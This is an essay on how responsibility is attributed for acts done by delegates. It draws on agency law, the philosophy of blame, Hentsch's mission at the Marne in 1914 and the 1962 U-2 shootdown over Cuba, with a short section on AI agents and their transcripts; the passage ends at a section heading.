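# Attributing responsibility for what delegated agents do

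## Orders, mandates and initiative

Firms, armies and governments do most of their work by delegation. A principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf another acts, passes a task to a delegate, who may be a subordinate, an employee or, in recent years, an AI system. When the delegate does something harmful, the people affected ask whose act it was. The principal may have given an order, which is an instruction to do that particular act, or a mandate, which is authority to pursue a goal and leaves the choice of acts to the delegate. Or the delegate may have acted on initiative, choosing an act that nobody had ordered. Blame and liability differ between these cases, and it is often unclear from the surviving documents which case applies.

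In an invented example, a clerk at a wholesale firm writes to a shopkeeper's bank, on the firm's paper, that the shopkeeper cannot pay his debts. The claim is false, but the bank calls in its loan and the shop closes. Each version of the example has the same letter and the same damage, and changes only what passed between the clerk and the firm's owner beforehand.

### One letter, three origins

If the owner dictated the letter knowing it was false, she is as much its author as if she had typed it herself. The clerk's responsibility depends on what he knew. If he believed that the shopkeeper was insolvent, he did not lie, though he passed on the owner's lie. If he knew the letter was false and could have refused, "I was told to" does not clear him, or not entirely. Porter's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), discusses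 a dispute about a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant for a landlord. Frances Kamm holds the landlord wholly responsible for the tenant's homelessness. Jeff McMahan answers that the lawyer's duty to her client does not oblige her to carry out the eviction, because she can resign. Porter sides with McMahan and holds that a delegate who knowingly does something impermissible, and was free to refuse, shares responsibility with the principal. That seems right for the clerk too, although a clerk with rent to pay is less free to quit than a lawyer with other clients. In military law, the clerk's excuse is called superior orders.

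Now suppose the owner told the clerk only to get the overdue accounts paid in his own way and not to bother her with the details. The clerk decides to send the bank a false letter to frighten the shopkeeper into paying. He is to blame for choosing to lie. The owner can be faulted for giving him a target with no limits and arranging not to hear how he met it.

It is arguable whether the letter fell within the clerk's mandate. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* gives the example of a person who agrees to repair someone's brakes. He doesn't need permission to choose a socket, but the request doesn't entitle him to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Writing to a bank falls somewhere between the two. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a widely cited summary of US law, bases a delegate's actual authority on what he reasonably believes the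 principal wants, given what she has conveyed to him. Under that test, the clerk could have had authority to write to banks even though nobody had mentioned them, but he probably had no authority to lie to them.

In the last version the owner had told the clerk never to contact customers' banks, and he did it anyway. He is now mainly responsible for the wrong, and he has also broken his duty to her, since a delegate must stay within the authority he has. Her share of the blame is limited to her earlier decisions about whom to hire, who could use the firm's paper, and whether to have the outgoing post read. Her legal position depends instead on his purpose. The American Law Institute excludes from an employer's liability any "independent course of conduct" that the employee did not intend to serve the employer at all. This covers a clerk who acted on a private grudge. It probably does not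 cover a clerk who disobeyed because he wanted the firm to get its money, and the firm may then have to compensate the shopkeeper for a letter that its owner had forbidden. This is vicarious liability, which means liability for another's wrong because of one's relation to the wrongdoer, without fault of one's own.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about the letter can easily talk past each other, because "responsible" has at least four senses here.

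Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. The postman who delivered the letter is one of the causes of what followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She clearly helped cause it, but it is doubtful that she is to blame. Blame also does not grow with the size of a person's causal contribution. Porter notes that parents can be morally responsible for a young child's mischief, even though the child was the main cause. So the owner cannot clear herself of blame by pointing out that the clerk did the typing.

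Moral blame is the judgement that a person did wrong and has no adequate excuse. Legal liability is an obligation to pay or to suffer a penalty, and it can fall on someone whom nobody blames, as in the case of the forbidden letter.

A person can also have a duty to answer for an outcome. The owner who forbade the letter may be blameless, but the shopkeeper can still reasonably ask her why this clerk had the firm's paper and who checked his work. Porter calls this responsibility as attributability. It makes a person open to moral appraisal and to demands for justification, and whether she also deserves blame depends on how good her answers are. Porter rejects the common inference that nobody is responsible when nobody is to blame.

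When the principal is a company or an army, it is less clear who must answer for what the agent does. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can itself be morally responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about the options and can control which one it takes. Porter accepts much of this but denies that a group understands anything. When a board votes, only its members understand the decision, so she holds them morally responsible. Courts don't need to settle this question, since a company can pay damages.

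The harder problem for anyone reconstructing events is that many people contributed to the outcome, and no one can separate out each contribution. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Porter reports Helen Nissenbaum's reply that responsibility can be obscure without being absent.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the person must have had adequate control over the act and been aware of what she was doing in the relevant respects. The entry's notes add that a minority treat knowledge as part of control. Delegation gives that view some support, since a principal cannot stop her agent from sending a letter she doesn't know about.

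Porter distinguishes two kinds of control, following John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Regulative control is the ability to do otherwise, which for a principal means the power to step in and stop the act. Guidance control means that the act comes from one's own reasons and responds to them. A person can have guidance control without regulative control. In a well-known thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt, a man decides to do something while a second man stands ready to force him if he wavers. The first man never wavers, and most people hold him responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. This suggests that guidance control can be enough for responsibility.

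An owner who dictates a letter has both guidance control, because the letter carries out her reasons, and the power to intervene, because she can tear it up. She loses guidance control once she delegates the choice. Porter's example is a boss who asks a subordinate to arrange a meeting. The boss can state her preferences in advance, complain afterwards about a room with no natural light, or take the job back. But while the subordinate is choosing, nothing guarantees that the choices follow the boss's reasons, because the boss is not making them. This is not a defect in the arrangement, since bosses delegate so that they do not have to make those choices. The boss keeps the power to intervene, but it is of little use unless she knows what is going on.

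The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the epistemic condition lists four things a person may need to be aware of to be morally responsible: the act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. The owner who gave the loose mandate knew she was setting an eager clerk on debtors but did not know about the letter. Philosophers disagree over whether that is enough to blame her. Some require her to have foreseen the kind of harm that followed, so they would blame her only if ruined credit had crossed her mind. Others require only a general belief that somebody might get hurt. Much of what principals say in their defence after a loose mandate goes wrong depends on which view is correct.

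Her ignorance may also be her own fault. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance does not excuse, at least not completely. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later, and "don't bother me with the details" seems to be a clear example. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that if blame requires awareness, the owner is to blame for the benighting act only if she was aware, when she spoke, that it was wrong and what it might lead to. If she said it out of habit, the question becomes how she acquired the habit, and blame for that requires awareness too. Taken strictly, this argument excuses a great many people, as its proponents accept. Critics find it implausible that a person could escape blame simply by taking care not to think. Many of them hold that a dormant belief is enough for blame, since a babysitter who forgets about an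 infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food still seems blameworthy.

Loss of control doesn't always remove responsibility either. Porter gives the example of a drunk driver who has little control over the car when he hits a child, but is still responsible because he chose to drink and then to drive. A principal can likewise be responsible because of the decision to delegate. The question is then what the owner could reasonably have expected when giving the instruction, rather than how much control the owner had at the time of the letter.

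### How the origins mix

The three origins overlap. The clerk with the loose mandate also acted on initiative, since he thought of the letter himself, and delegates have varying degrees of discretion. Principals can also push a delegate towards an act without ordering it, which an investigator who looks only for an order will miss. The owner might promise the clerk a bonus for every debt he collects by Friday, see the draft on his desk and walk past it, or remark that somebody ought to tell that man's bank.

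The American Law Institute's test of authority covers some hints, because a hint can give a delegate reasonable grounds to believe that the principal wishes the act done. DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter for the Institute's summary, notes in *Ratification* that it is also relevant whether the principal knew of similar earlier acts and acquiesced in them. A separate doctrine, command responsibility, makes military superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish.

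A principal can also adopt an act after the fact. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the delegate had had authority all along. *4.7 Ratification*, from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. According to DeMott, silence alone is normally not enough, though a court may infer consent when the principal keeps the benefit. If the shopkeeper pays the firm just before he closes, and the owner, who now knows about the letter, keeps the money, a court might infer consent, but she could answer that he owed her the money anyway. DeMott allows the defence that the principal had an independent claim to the benefit.

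Ratification changes the legal consequences of an act but not who thought of it, and later approval is poor evidence of whose idea it was. DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see how things turn out before deciding whether to adopt the act. An owner who praises the clerk once the money is in would have done so whether or not she had ordered the letter. She may also ratify an act she dislikes because disowning it would be worse for her. DeMott also cautions that many delegates who exceed their authority are mistaken rather than rogues, and that principals' own accounts of whether they authorised an act may be unreliable.

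### Testing a contested record

Suppose the clerk now claims that the owner told him to write the letter, and the owner claims that she never heard of it. Four questions help in assessing any documents that turn up.

- Did the author make the record at the time? A diary entry from the afternoon of the letter is worth more than a statement that the clerk drafts after his dismissal, when he knows what the dispute is about.
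- Is it independent of the other accounts? If a colleague confirms the order but heard of it from the clerk, there is still only one witness.
- Did the author have an interest in the answer? Here both do. An admission that hurts the person who makes it deserves more trust than a denial that helps.
- Who has held it since? A letter book that spent two years in the owner's safe may have lost a page.

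A document can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the clerk's diary entry dates from the right day, but he may have written it to protect himself.

Disputes often concern a written order that nobody can find. How much its absence proves depends on how the principal usually gave orders. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an order was 50 per cent before anyone searched. If the principal gave nine in ten orders orally, finding no written order lowers that probability to about 47 per cent. If she put nineteen in twenty in writing and kept every copy, it falls to about 5 per cent. Where orders are normally oral or secret, the lack of a written one is weak evidence that nobody gave the order, and no evidence that somebody did.

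### AI agents and their transcripts

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to generate text) that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and chooses its own steps. The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent. A transcript is the stored record of the agent's inputs, its reasoning text (working notes the model generates as it goes) and its tool calls (commands it sends to other software). *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic AI systems" for long-running systems that remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour.

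Calling a computer program a delegate describes its job without settling its legal status. In the law of agency, a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, as Kleinberger (2011) points out, and the American Law Institute's definition requires an agent to consent to act. In Porter's analysis, human instructions leave much of an autonomous system's behaviour undetermined, so its acts will more often resemble those of the clerk working under a loose mandate than those of the clerk taking dictation. Leibo and colleagues expect owners to argue that they neither directly controlled nor foresaw what their systems did, and some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it. Software writes transcripts while the agent acts, which gives investigators a record made at the time that the clerk's office lacked. However,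 the operator or the developer will often hold the only copy, and either may have an interest in what it shows.

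## The German retreat from the Marne, 1914

In early September 1914 a gap of about fifty kilometres opened on the right wing of the German advance on Paris, between the First Army, under Alexander von Kluck, and the Second Army, under Karl von Bülow. The First Army had turned to meet a French attack on the river Ourcq, and British troops were marching into the gap. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, was directing the campaign from Luxembourg, and by the morning of 8 September he had heard nothing from either army for two days. He sent a staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to the front with spoken instructions, and nobody wrote down how much authority they gave him. By the afternoon of the next day both armies were retreating, and Germany had lost its chance of a quick victory over France.

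### Two days on the road

In *The Marne, 1914* (2009), the historian Holger Herwig reconstructed the journey partly from extracts of 1914 diaries that became available only after East Germany collapsed in 1990. Moltke discussed the mission with Hentsch, the head of intelligence; Gerhard Tappen, his chief of operations; and Wilhelm von Dommes, another staff officer. Dommes volunteered to go, but Moltke preferred Hentsch, who had visited both armies three days earlier. Moltke and Hentsch spoke alone at about 9 a.m., and neither took notes. Hentsch left an hour later with two captains, Georg König and Hans Koeppen. In the car he told König that he regretted having no written orders and feared that he would become the scapegoat.

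Hentsch first visited the Fifth, Fourth and Third Armies, where he found no cause for alarm, and reached Bülow's headquarters in the château of Montmort at 6.45 p.m. Bülow said his army's position was extremely serious and blamed Kluck for it. Either he or his operations officer, Arthur Matthes, called the Second Army *Schlacke* (cinders). Hentsch replied that the First Army would have to pull back from the Ourcq, and that he had full authority to order this if necessary. Bülow objected that the enemy had not yet broken through. He then learned by telephone that the French had pierced his line near Montmirail, and ordered his right wing back fifteen to twenty kilometres.

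Hentsch stayed the night. Between 5 and 6 a.m. he met Matthes and Bülow's chief of staff, Otto von Lauenstein, in the garden while Bülow slept. They agreed that the Second Army could hold only if the First Army broke off its battle and closed up with it. If Kluck refused, Lauenstein would order the Second Army to retreat behind the Marne. Hentsch left at 6 a.m. An airman then reported five enemy columns heading for the gap, and at 9.02 a.m. Bülow told the neighbouring armies that he was retreating.

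Hentsch's eighty-kilometre drive to the First Army at Mareuil took more than five hours. He passed through fleeing supply columns, and German reservists shot at his car. He arrived at 11.30 a.m. according to Herwig, or about midday according to Hentsch himself. Kluck's chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, told him that the First Army was about to turn the French flank. Hentsch answered that the Second Army was now only cinders and that all the armies had to go back. He drew the First Army's line of retreat on Kuhl's map in charcoal and, when Kuhl objected, invoked his full powers. Kluck was two or three hundred metres away, but neither man sent for him. Hentsch drove off at 1 p.m., and Kluck ordered the retreat fifteen minutes later.

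### Could he order a retreat, or only steer one?

The broad reading of Hentsch's mandate allowed him to order the right wing back to a line between Sainte-Menehould and Soissons if he judged that the First Army's position made it necessary. The narrow reading allowed him only to direct a retreat that had already begun, in order to close the gap between the armies.

Hentsch took the broad view of his powers from the start. He gave it to König in the car, before there was any retreat to justify, though he was already expecting blame, and he repeated it to Bülow and Kuhl. *The Scapegoat of the Battle of the Marne, 1914* (Edmonds, 1922) quotes a written statement in which he claimed that he was "expressly given full powers" to issue orders for the supreme command. Kluck also had a reason to want this to be true. His memoir, *The March on Paris and the Battle of the Marne* (1920), argues that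 the supreme command imposed the retreat on him, which requires that Hentsch had the power to impose it.

The narrow reading appears in the finding of the 1917 inquiry, which Erich Ludendorff signed, and in a pamphlet that Tappen published after the war. Tappen had helped to plan the mission and bore some of the blame for the defeat, so it suited him to say that the supreme command had never considered starting a retreat. He added that the discussion in Luxembourg had stressed holding out. According to Edmonds, a retired British brigadier general, Kuhl and the Third Army's commander publicly doubted Tappen's statements, and even Tappen did not claim that holding out was part of Hentsch's instructions.

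Hentsch himself once came close to the narrow version. Back in Luxembourg on 10 September, he told Moltke that the First Army had already issued orders to withdraw and that he had only tried to steer it in the right direction. Herwig calls this disingenuous. Hentsch was describing what he had done rather than what he was allowed to do, but he would have had less need to say this if he had been sure of his powers.

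Herwig thinks Moltke most likely gave Hentsch the broad power, and he is probably right. Hentsch claimed to have it before he used it, and on 9 September, before Hentsch returned, Moltke was already urging the Kaiser to approve a withdrawal along the whole line. Neither fact establishes what the two men said in private.

### The evidence

The four tests of date, independence, interest and custody apply first to Hentsch's report of 15 September 1914. Herwig calls it the single contemporary document on the mission, which is not quite right, because Matthes made notes after the meeting at Montmort and the First Army recorded Hentsch's visit in its war diary. Those papers concern what happened at the two headquarters. The report is the closest thing to a contemporary account of what Moltke had told Hentsch in Luxembourg.

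Hentsch explained himself to the staff only a week later, but by then the retreat had become a defeat and the staff had just lost Moltke, who had sent him. Herwig writes in an article for HistoryNet that on 14 September the chief of the Kaiser's military cabinet persuaded the Kaiser to put Moltke on sick leave. König's testimony helps to show that Hentsch did not invent his full powers afterwards, but König had heard of them from Hentsch, so Hentsch is still the only witness to what Moltke said.

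The publication history of Hentsch's statement also raises problems. A military weekly printed it in instalments in 1920, and the passage on full powers came late. Edmonds quotes the statement without dating it. It is probably the report of 15 September, but in parts of it Hentsch responds to the First Army's war diary, so some of it may be later. Its most credible claim is that Hentsch ordered the First Army to retreat, an admission that contradicts the milder account he had given Moltke on 10 September.

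The recollections of Moltke's staff are weaker evidence. Tappen and Dommes submitted their accounts about ten years later to the Reichsarchiv, the state archive whose historians wrote the German official history. Both had attended the general discussion but not the private talk. The Kaiser and half a dozen staff officers said that Moltke did nothing in that talk to correct Hentsch's understanding, but none of them had been there either. Several of these men also had their own part in the campaign to defend. The diarists themselves supplied the archive's extracts, and its historians found almost nothing about the mission in the General Staff's files. Moltke had also written a defence, but officials stopped its publication after his death in 1916.

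Kuhl told the inquiry in April 1917 that Hentsch had not exceeded his authority, even though Hentsch had overruled him. This testimony also protected Kuhl, because if Hentsch had no authority, Kuhl had given up a battle on the word of a junior officer. Kuhl could not know what Moltke had said in Luxembourg. He knew only what a staff emissary could normally do.

Kuhl met Hentsch at Mareuil, and accounts of the meeting conflict. In the First Army's war diary, Kuhl warns that his troops are in the middle of an attack, and Hentsch insists on retreat whatever further information might arrive. In Hentsch's version, Kuhl greeted him in the village street by saying that the First Army could not stay if the Second went back. Hentsch also claimed that the staff wrote the diary entry only on the following day. Edmonds believes him, reasoning that armies in retreat keep diaries this way. Hentsch's version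 is partly supported by a message the First Army sent Bülow before he arrived, saying that its left wing was pulling back. But this message concerned only one wing, and Herwig found no document showing that Kuhl had already ordered a general withdrawal.

### The inquiry of 1917

Hentsch had asked for an inquiry in 1914 but got one only after Ludendorff and Paul von Hindenburg took over the supreme command. In his memorandum of 24 May 1917, which Edmonds prints in full, Ludendorff adopts the narrow reading. He states that Bülow decided independently to retreat, that this was the situation Hentsch's instructions provided for, and that Hentsch could therefore give the First Army a binding order. He concludes that Hentsch kept to his instructions.

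The memorandum is late evidence of what Moltke said. He was dead by then, so only Hentsch could be questioned. Ludendorff had no part in the decisions at the Marne and so had little to defend personally, but the army may have found it convenient to hold a dead chief responsible for everything. Some of the detail is also doubtful. According to the memorandum, Moltke sent Hentsch to all five armies, but Herwig believes that Hentsch himself chose to visit all five instead of driving straight to the two in danger.

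The inquiry cleared Hentsch on a narrower mandate than the one he claimed, but the difference hardly mattered at Mareuil. The Second Army was already falling back by midday on 9 September, so he could direct the retreat under either mandate, provided that directing it included calling off an army that was still attacking, as Ludendorff assumed it did.

Hentsch's conduct at Montmort the evening before is harder to judge. No general retreat had begun when he told Bülow that the First Army would have to go back. The memorandum calls Bülow's decision to retreat independent, but Bülow had just heard that warning from the supreme command's emissary. If it influenced him, Hentsch helped cause the retreat that then entitled him to give orders, a possibility the memorandum does not consider.

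### Mission command

Moltke's vagueness was not unusual in the German army. Its officers practised *Auftragstaktik*, usually translated as mission command, in which a superior states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose the means and adapt on their own initiative as conditions change. Sonnenberger (2014), a German officer, argues in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I* that this system suited the war of 1870, when the army that first met the enemy held him in front while neighbouring armies marched towards the sound of the guns and attacked his flanks. The plan of 1914 needed several armies to wheel through Belgium and France on a tight timetable, and Sonnenberger found no evidence that anyone had discussed what this change demanded of the command system. Doctrine exempted commanders from reporting during a battle, and they saw little need to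 keep Moltke's headquarters in Luxembourg or each other informed.

According to the HistoryNet article, Moltke had made it known in peacetime that commanding generals needed to know only his intentions, and that an officer from headquarters could convey these orally. Edmonds cites a custom dating from 1870–71 that let headquarters liaison officers give orders in the chief's name if necessary. But none of the four officers Moltke sent to the Sixth Army in Lorraine earlier in the campaign had authority to direct its operations. The Kaiser warned one of them, Dommes, not to let his suggestions sound like an order. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, an essay on the German command in 1914, describes how Dommes explained Moltke's wish for a fighting retreat to the army's commander, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who decided to attack instead. Herwig treats these missions as precedents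 for Hentsch's. They do show that Moltke had sent officers with spoken instructions before, but they count against the idea that such an officer could normally order a retreat.

Mission command makes such disputes likely because both sides take much of the mandate for granted, and nobody can check afterwards what they assumed. The extent of the delegate's authority may also depend on the delegate's own judgement. If Hentsch could order a retreat when it was "necessary", anyone who later thought it unnecessary could say that he had exceeded his authority as well as misjudged the tactics.

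Moltke could still have given the mandate in a two-line note that set out whether Hentsch might start a retreat and on what condition. Hentsch would have been just as free to judge the situation. Since Moltke habitually gave instructions orally, the lack of a written order is hardly evidence against the broad reading of the mandate.

### Moltke, Hentsch and the army commanders

Moltke was responsible for the unwritten mandate and for leaving Hentsch to use it without him. He had some excuse, since wireless messages took eight to twelve hours and he believed that neither he nor Tappen could leave Luxembourg. But Hentsch wanted written orders and Moltke declined to give them, even though bad communications made precise orders more important. His French counterpart, Joseph Joffre, drove constantly to his armies' headquarters to settle such matters in person.

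On 10 September Moltke received Hentsch's report with relief. His approval resembles ratification, but ratification requires knowing the relevant facts, and Hentsch had misdescribed what happened at Mareuil. Moltke was evidently content with a retreat, but his approval does not show that he knew who had ordered it.

Hentsch was responsible for how he used the mandate. He spent most of a day on armies that were in no immediate danger and a night at Montmort, for reasons he never explained. He then passed on the remark about cinders as if it were an assessment, and left Mareuil without seeing the First Army's commander, whose battle he had ended. But he was not careless throughout. By his own account, he asked Kuhl whether the First Army, if it won that day, could support the Second with its whole force the next day, and Kuhl said it could not.

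Whether Hentsch's decision was bad depends on whether the Germans needed to retreat, which is still an open question. Edmonds thinks the retreat saved them from a worse disaster, since the enemy had turned both their flanks and no reinforcements were near. Herwig thinks there had been no major breakthrough and the Second Army should have stood firm. On either view, Hentsch can be faulted for misleading Kuhl and Moltke.

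The army commanders far outranked Hentsch. Bülow, the most senior German general in the field, ordered his own retreat without consulting Moltke or Kluck, while four trains of his telephone troops sat idle. He later wrote that he had acted in agreement with Hentsch. But the decisive air report came after Hentsch had left, and Herwig holds Bülow responsible for starting the retreat. That seems right for the Second Army, even if Hentsch's pessimism contributed.

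Kluck and Kuhl have a better excuse, because they had an explicit order from a man who claimed to speak for Moltke, and their neighbour was already leaving. Still, they could have checked. Kuhl had aircraft but did not send an officer to Bülow. Herwig argues that a demand for written orders would have taken two days to answer, long enough to finish the battle on the Ourcq. That may be too confident, given the British in the gap. But Kluck and Kuhl did not obey every order without question. Kluck had crossed the Marne against Moltke's instructions. On 5 September, when Hentsch brought orders to turn the army towards Paris, Kuhl accepted his assurance that there was no hurry, and the army pressed on south. Because they had used an emissary's word to justify their own plans, they had little right to complain when the next visit went against them.

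### Why the blame stayed with Hentsch

The inquiry's finding was sent only to army staffs, down to divisional level, and the public did not see it until September 1920. By then, according to Edmonds, rumours from Berlin had first blamed the Saxon troops of the Third Army. Later rumours said that a Saxon staff officer had given Prussian troops an order without authority and had been court-martialled and shot. Hentsch was in the Saxon army, but he was never court-martialled. He died in February 1918 after a gallbladder operation, before the generals began publishing their memoirs.

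The finding was also limited to Hentsch's authority. Ludendorff left it to later historians to decide whether the retreat was necessary, so a reader could accept the finding and still believe that Hentsch had thrown away a victory.

Many officers wanted to believe that, since it meant the army had not lost the battle. Bülow and Kluck had kept their standing. Bülow became a field marshal in January 1915, and Kluck led the First Army until he was wounded that March. The official history gave about fifty pages to Hentsch's mission. Herwig judges that it lost its usual objectivity there, describing every German unit as on the verge of breaking through until Hentsch arrived. As late as 1965, Bülow's former deputy adjutant wrote that France would have agreed to a ceasefire within two weeks if Hentsch's car had hit a tree.

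## The U-2 shot down over Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 two Soviet generals in Cuba made a decision of similar weight to Hentsch's when they had an American U-2 spy plane shot down. Hentsch insisted that his chief had authorised him, but one of the generals later said that they had made the decision by themselves. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to the island, U-2s had photographed them, and President Kennedy had responded with a naval blockade. On 27 October, while Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were exchanging proposals, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile brought down the plane near the town of Banes and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Several of Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Kremlin had ordered the attack.

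### The morning of 27 October

Serhii Plokhy, a Harvard historian, reconstructed the flight in an article for Air & Space Forces Magazine. Soviet radar picked up Anderson at 9.12 a.m. over Cayo Coco, off the north coast. Eight minutes later he was above Camagüey, where the Soviet air defence division had its headquarters. He flew south to Manzanillo, turned east, passed over the American naval base at Guantanamo and swung back along the north coast. The regimental commanders pressed the duty officer at Camagüey, Major Nikolai Serovoi, to let them fire. Serovoi called the Soviet forces' headquarters, a bunker near Havana, where General Stepan Grechko, the deputy commander for air defence, was on duty.

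The decision belonged to General Issa Pliyev, who commanded all Soviet forces in Cuba. Pliyev had kidney disease and had gone to rest after a sleepless night. According to Michael Tougias, writing for HistoryNet, an aide answered the first call and said Pliyev was unavailable, and a second call did not reach him. General Leonid Garbuz, another deputy, reached the command post at about 10 a.m. When the radar operator warned that the plane would soon be back over Guantanamo, Grechko said he had decided to shoot it down. "I guess we'll both answer for it," he told Garbuz, who agreed. The U-2 vanished from the screens for a few minutes, but the order stood. When the plane reappeared, the crew at Banes fired two missiles.

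Garbuz is the only known source for the conversation in the bunker, and his accounts differ. In the version Plokhy uses, Grechko argues that the plane must not get home with its photographs. In the version the National Security Archive (2008) published with the journalist Michael Dobbs's research, Garbuz makes that argument himself, and Grechko thinks briefly and says, "let's take responsibility ourselves". Garbuz blames himself in both versions, which is a reason to believe his claim that no order came from above. His accounts are weaker evidence of which man first wanted to fire. Serovoi's recollections confirm that an order reached Camagüey, but he was not in the bunker.

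Dobbs suggests that the generals feared Anderson had photographed a forward position for nuclear cruise missiles, fifteen miles from Guantanamo, which he had just flown over. This is a better motive for the shooting than preventing photographs of the missile sites. Low-flying American jets had been crossing those sites since 23 October, and on the evening of the 26th Pliyev and Garbuz had concluded that the Americans had found many of them.

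### What the standing orders allowed

On 26 October Pliyev telegraphed Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck Soviet sites. Khrushchev and the defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, approved. Serovoi recalled that at about 8 a.m. the next day, with heavy rain making an attack less likely, Pliyev told units to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly. Plokhy adds that Grechko and Garbuz both knew of a ban on firing at American planes without Pliyev's personal order. Neither rule allowed them to shoot at a plane that was taking photographs, so they acted on their own initiative against a restrictive standing order, like the clerk who sent a letter after being told never to write to banks.

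Some officers found the rules less clear. Colonel Grigory Danilevich, who was at Camagüey, later said that the authorisation to use the missiles was "not a clear one". Tougias reports that some commanders thought they could fire if they sensed an attack coming during an overflight. That reading was understandable, because the island expected an invasion. Fidel Castro had just written to Khrushchev that aggression was "almost inevitable" within 24 to 72 hours. Tougias also writes that the two generals agreed they had the authority to decide. But Garbuz did not claim to have mistaken the U-2 for the start of an attack, and the generals' talk of having to answer for the decision suggests that they were unsure of their authority.

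It is less certain that Moscow had forbidden the shot. Plokhy writes that the generals broke explicit orders from Moscow, but he quotes no such order from before the shot. Garbuz recalled that Pliyev had asked Malinovsky more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer. Pliyev evidently thought he needed permission, but by this account Moscow had not refused it. The first unmistakable evidence of a ban is a telegram Malinovsky sent at 6.30 p.m. on 28 October, which mentions "the order not to use S-75s", the type of missile that hit Anderson's plane. He did not say when he had given that order, and it may have followed the shootdown.

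Malinovsky was much clearer about nuclear weapons, and he could have been equally clear about spy planes. At a session of 22–23 October, the Soviet leaders had discussed when Pliyev might use nuclear weapons; the Cold War International History Project (2022) reproduces the minutes. At 4.30 p.m. on 27 October, half an hour before Anderson crossed the coast by Moscow's timing, Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev could not use them without orders from Moscow. His message survives as *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), with PAVLOV being the code name for Pliyev.

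### "The change of orders"

Kennedy and his advisers heard the news in the late afternoon. A hidden recorder captured their reactions, which the journal *International Security* published as *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*. Kennedy asked how to reconcile Khrushchev's message of the previous night with "the change of orders". John McCone, the director of the CIA, spoke of "a new order" that defied Khrushchev's public statements. Another adviser said that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might fire on its own, but that when a Russian crew fired a missile it was "not any accident".

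They had some grounds for thinking so, since Soviet crews manned the missiles and had left earlier U-2s alone, and Khrushchev had followed his conciliatory letter with a tougher one that morning. But they assumed that the crews always obeyed Moscow, so any change in what the crews did had to mean a change in what Moscow wanted. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was more careful and said the pattern had changed but they did not know why. Llewellyn Thompson, an adviser on Soviet affairs, had already warned against drawing conclusions from fire on a reconnaissance plane, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). Vice President Johnson later imagined "some crazy Russian captain" pulling a trigger, but he was worrying about future low-level flights with flares and did not connect the idea with Anderson.

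At the same meeting, the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, reported that another U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigational error, so the advisers could compare the shootdown with an unordered act on their own side. Thomas Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, notes that the American fighters that took off to defend the plane carried nuclear-tipped missiles. The National Security Archive (2022) quotes Kennedy's comment that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word", which could also have described the Soviet army.

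Mistaking the generals' decision for Khrushchev's could have started a war. Days earlier, Kennedy had agreed that if a missile brought down a U-2, eight aircraft would destroy the site within two hours. McNamara now proposed attacking the site at dawn. He said that if the firing continued, the United States would lose planes every day and would have to launch an all-out air attack on Cuba, and an invasion would almost certainly follow. He said the Soviet Union would then probably strike the American missiles in Turkey, and NATO would have to hit Soviet ships or bases in the Black Sea.

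Soviet forces might also have used tactical nuclear weapons if the United States had invaded. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov said in 1992 that commanders in Cuba had authority to use them against a landing, and he produced a draft order. Malinovsky had not signed it, but Gribkov and other Soviet veterans said he had given the authority orally. The National Security Archive describes the question as still disputed. Malinovsky's telegram of 27 October had removed any such authority on paper, but Grechko and Garbuz had just overridden a restriction on firing, in conditions far less desperate than an invasion.

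Kennedy decided to wait. According to Tougias, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, complained that the president had "chickened out again". Yet the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, made in 1976, show that LeMay opposed attacking a single missile site because it would invite retaliation for little gain. He wanted the full air attack on Cuba within two days instead, and had wanted it before the U-2 was lost.

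That night Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, about the shootdown. Dobrynin (1962), in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, reported that Kennedy said the military was demanding to "respond to fire with fire". Kennedy also conveyed the offer that ended the crisis, under which the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba and the American ones would later leave Turkey. Khrushchev accepted the next day. Plokhy considers the shootdown, and the fear that it might lead to all-out war, a key factor in that decision.

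### Did the Cubans do it?

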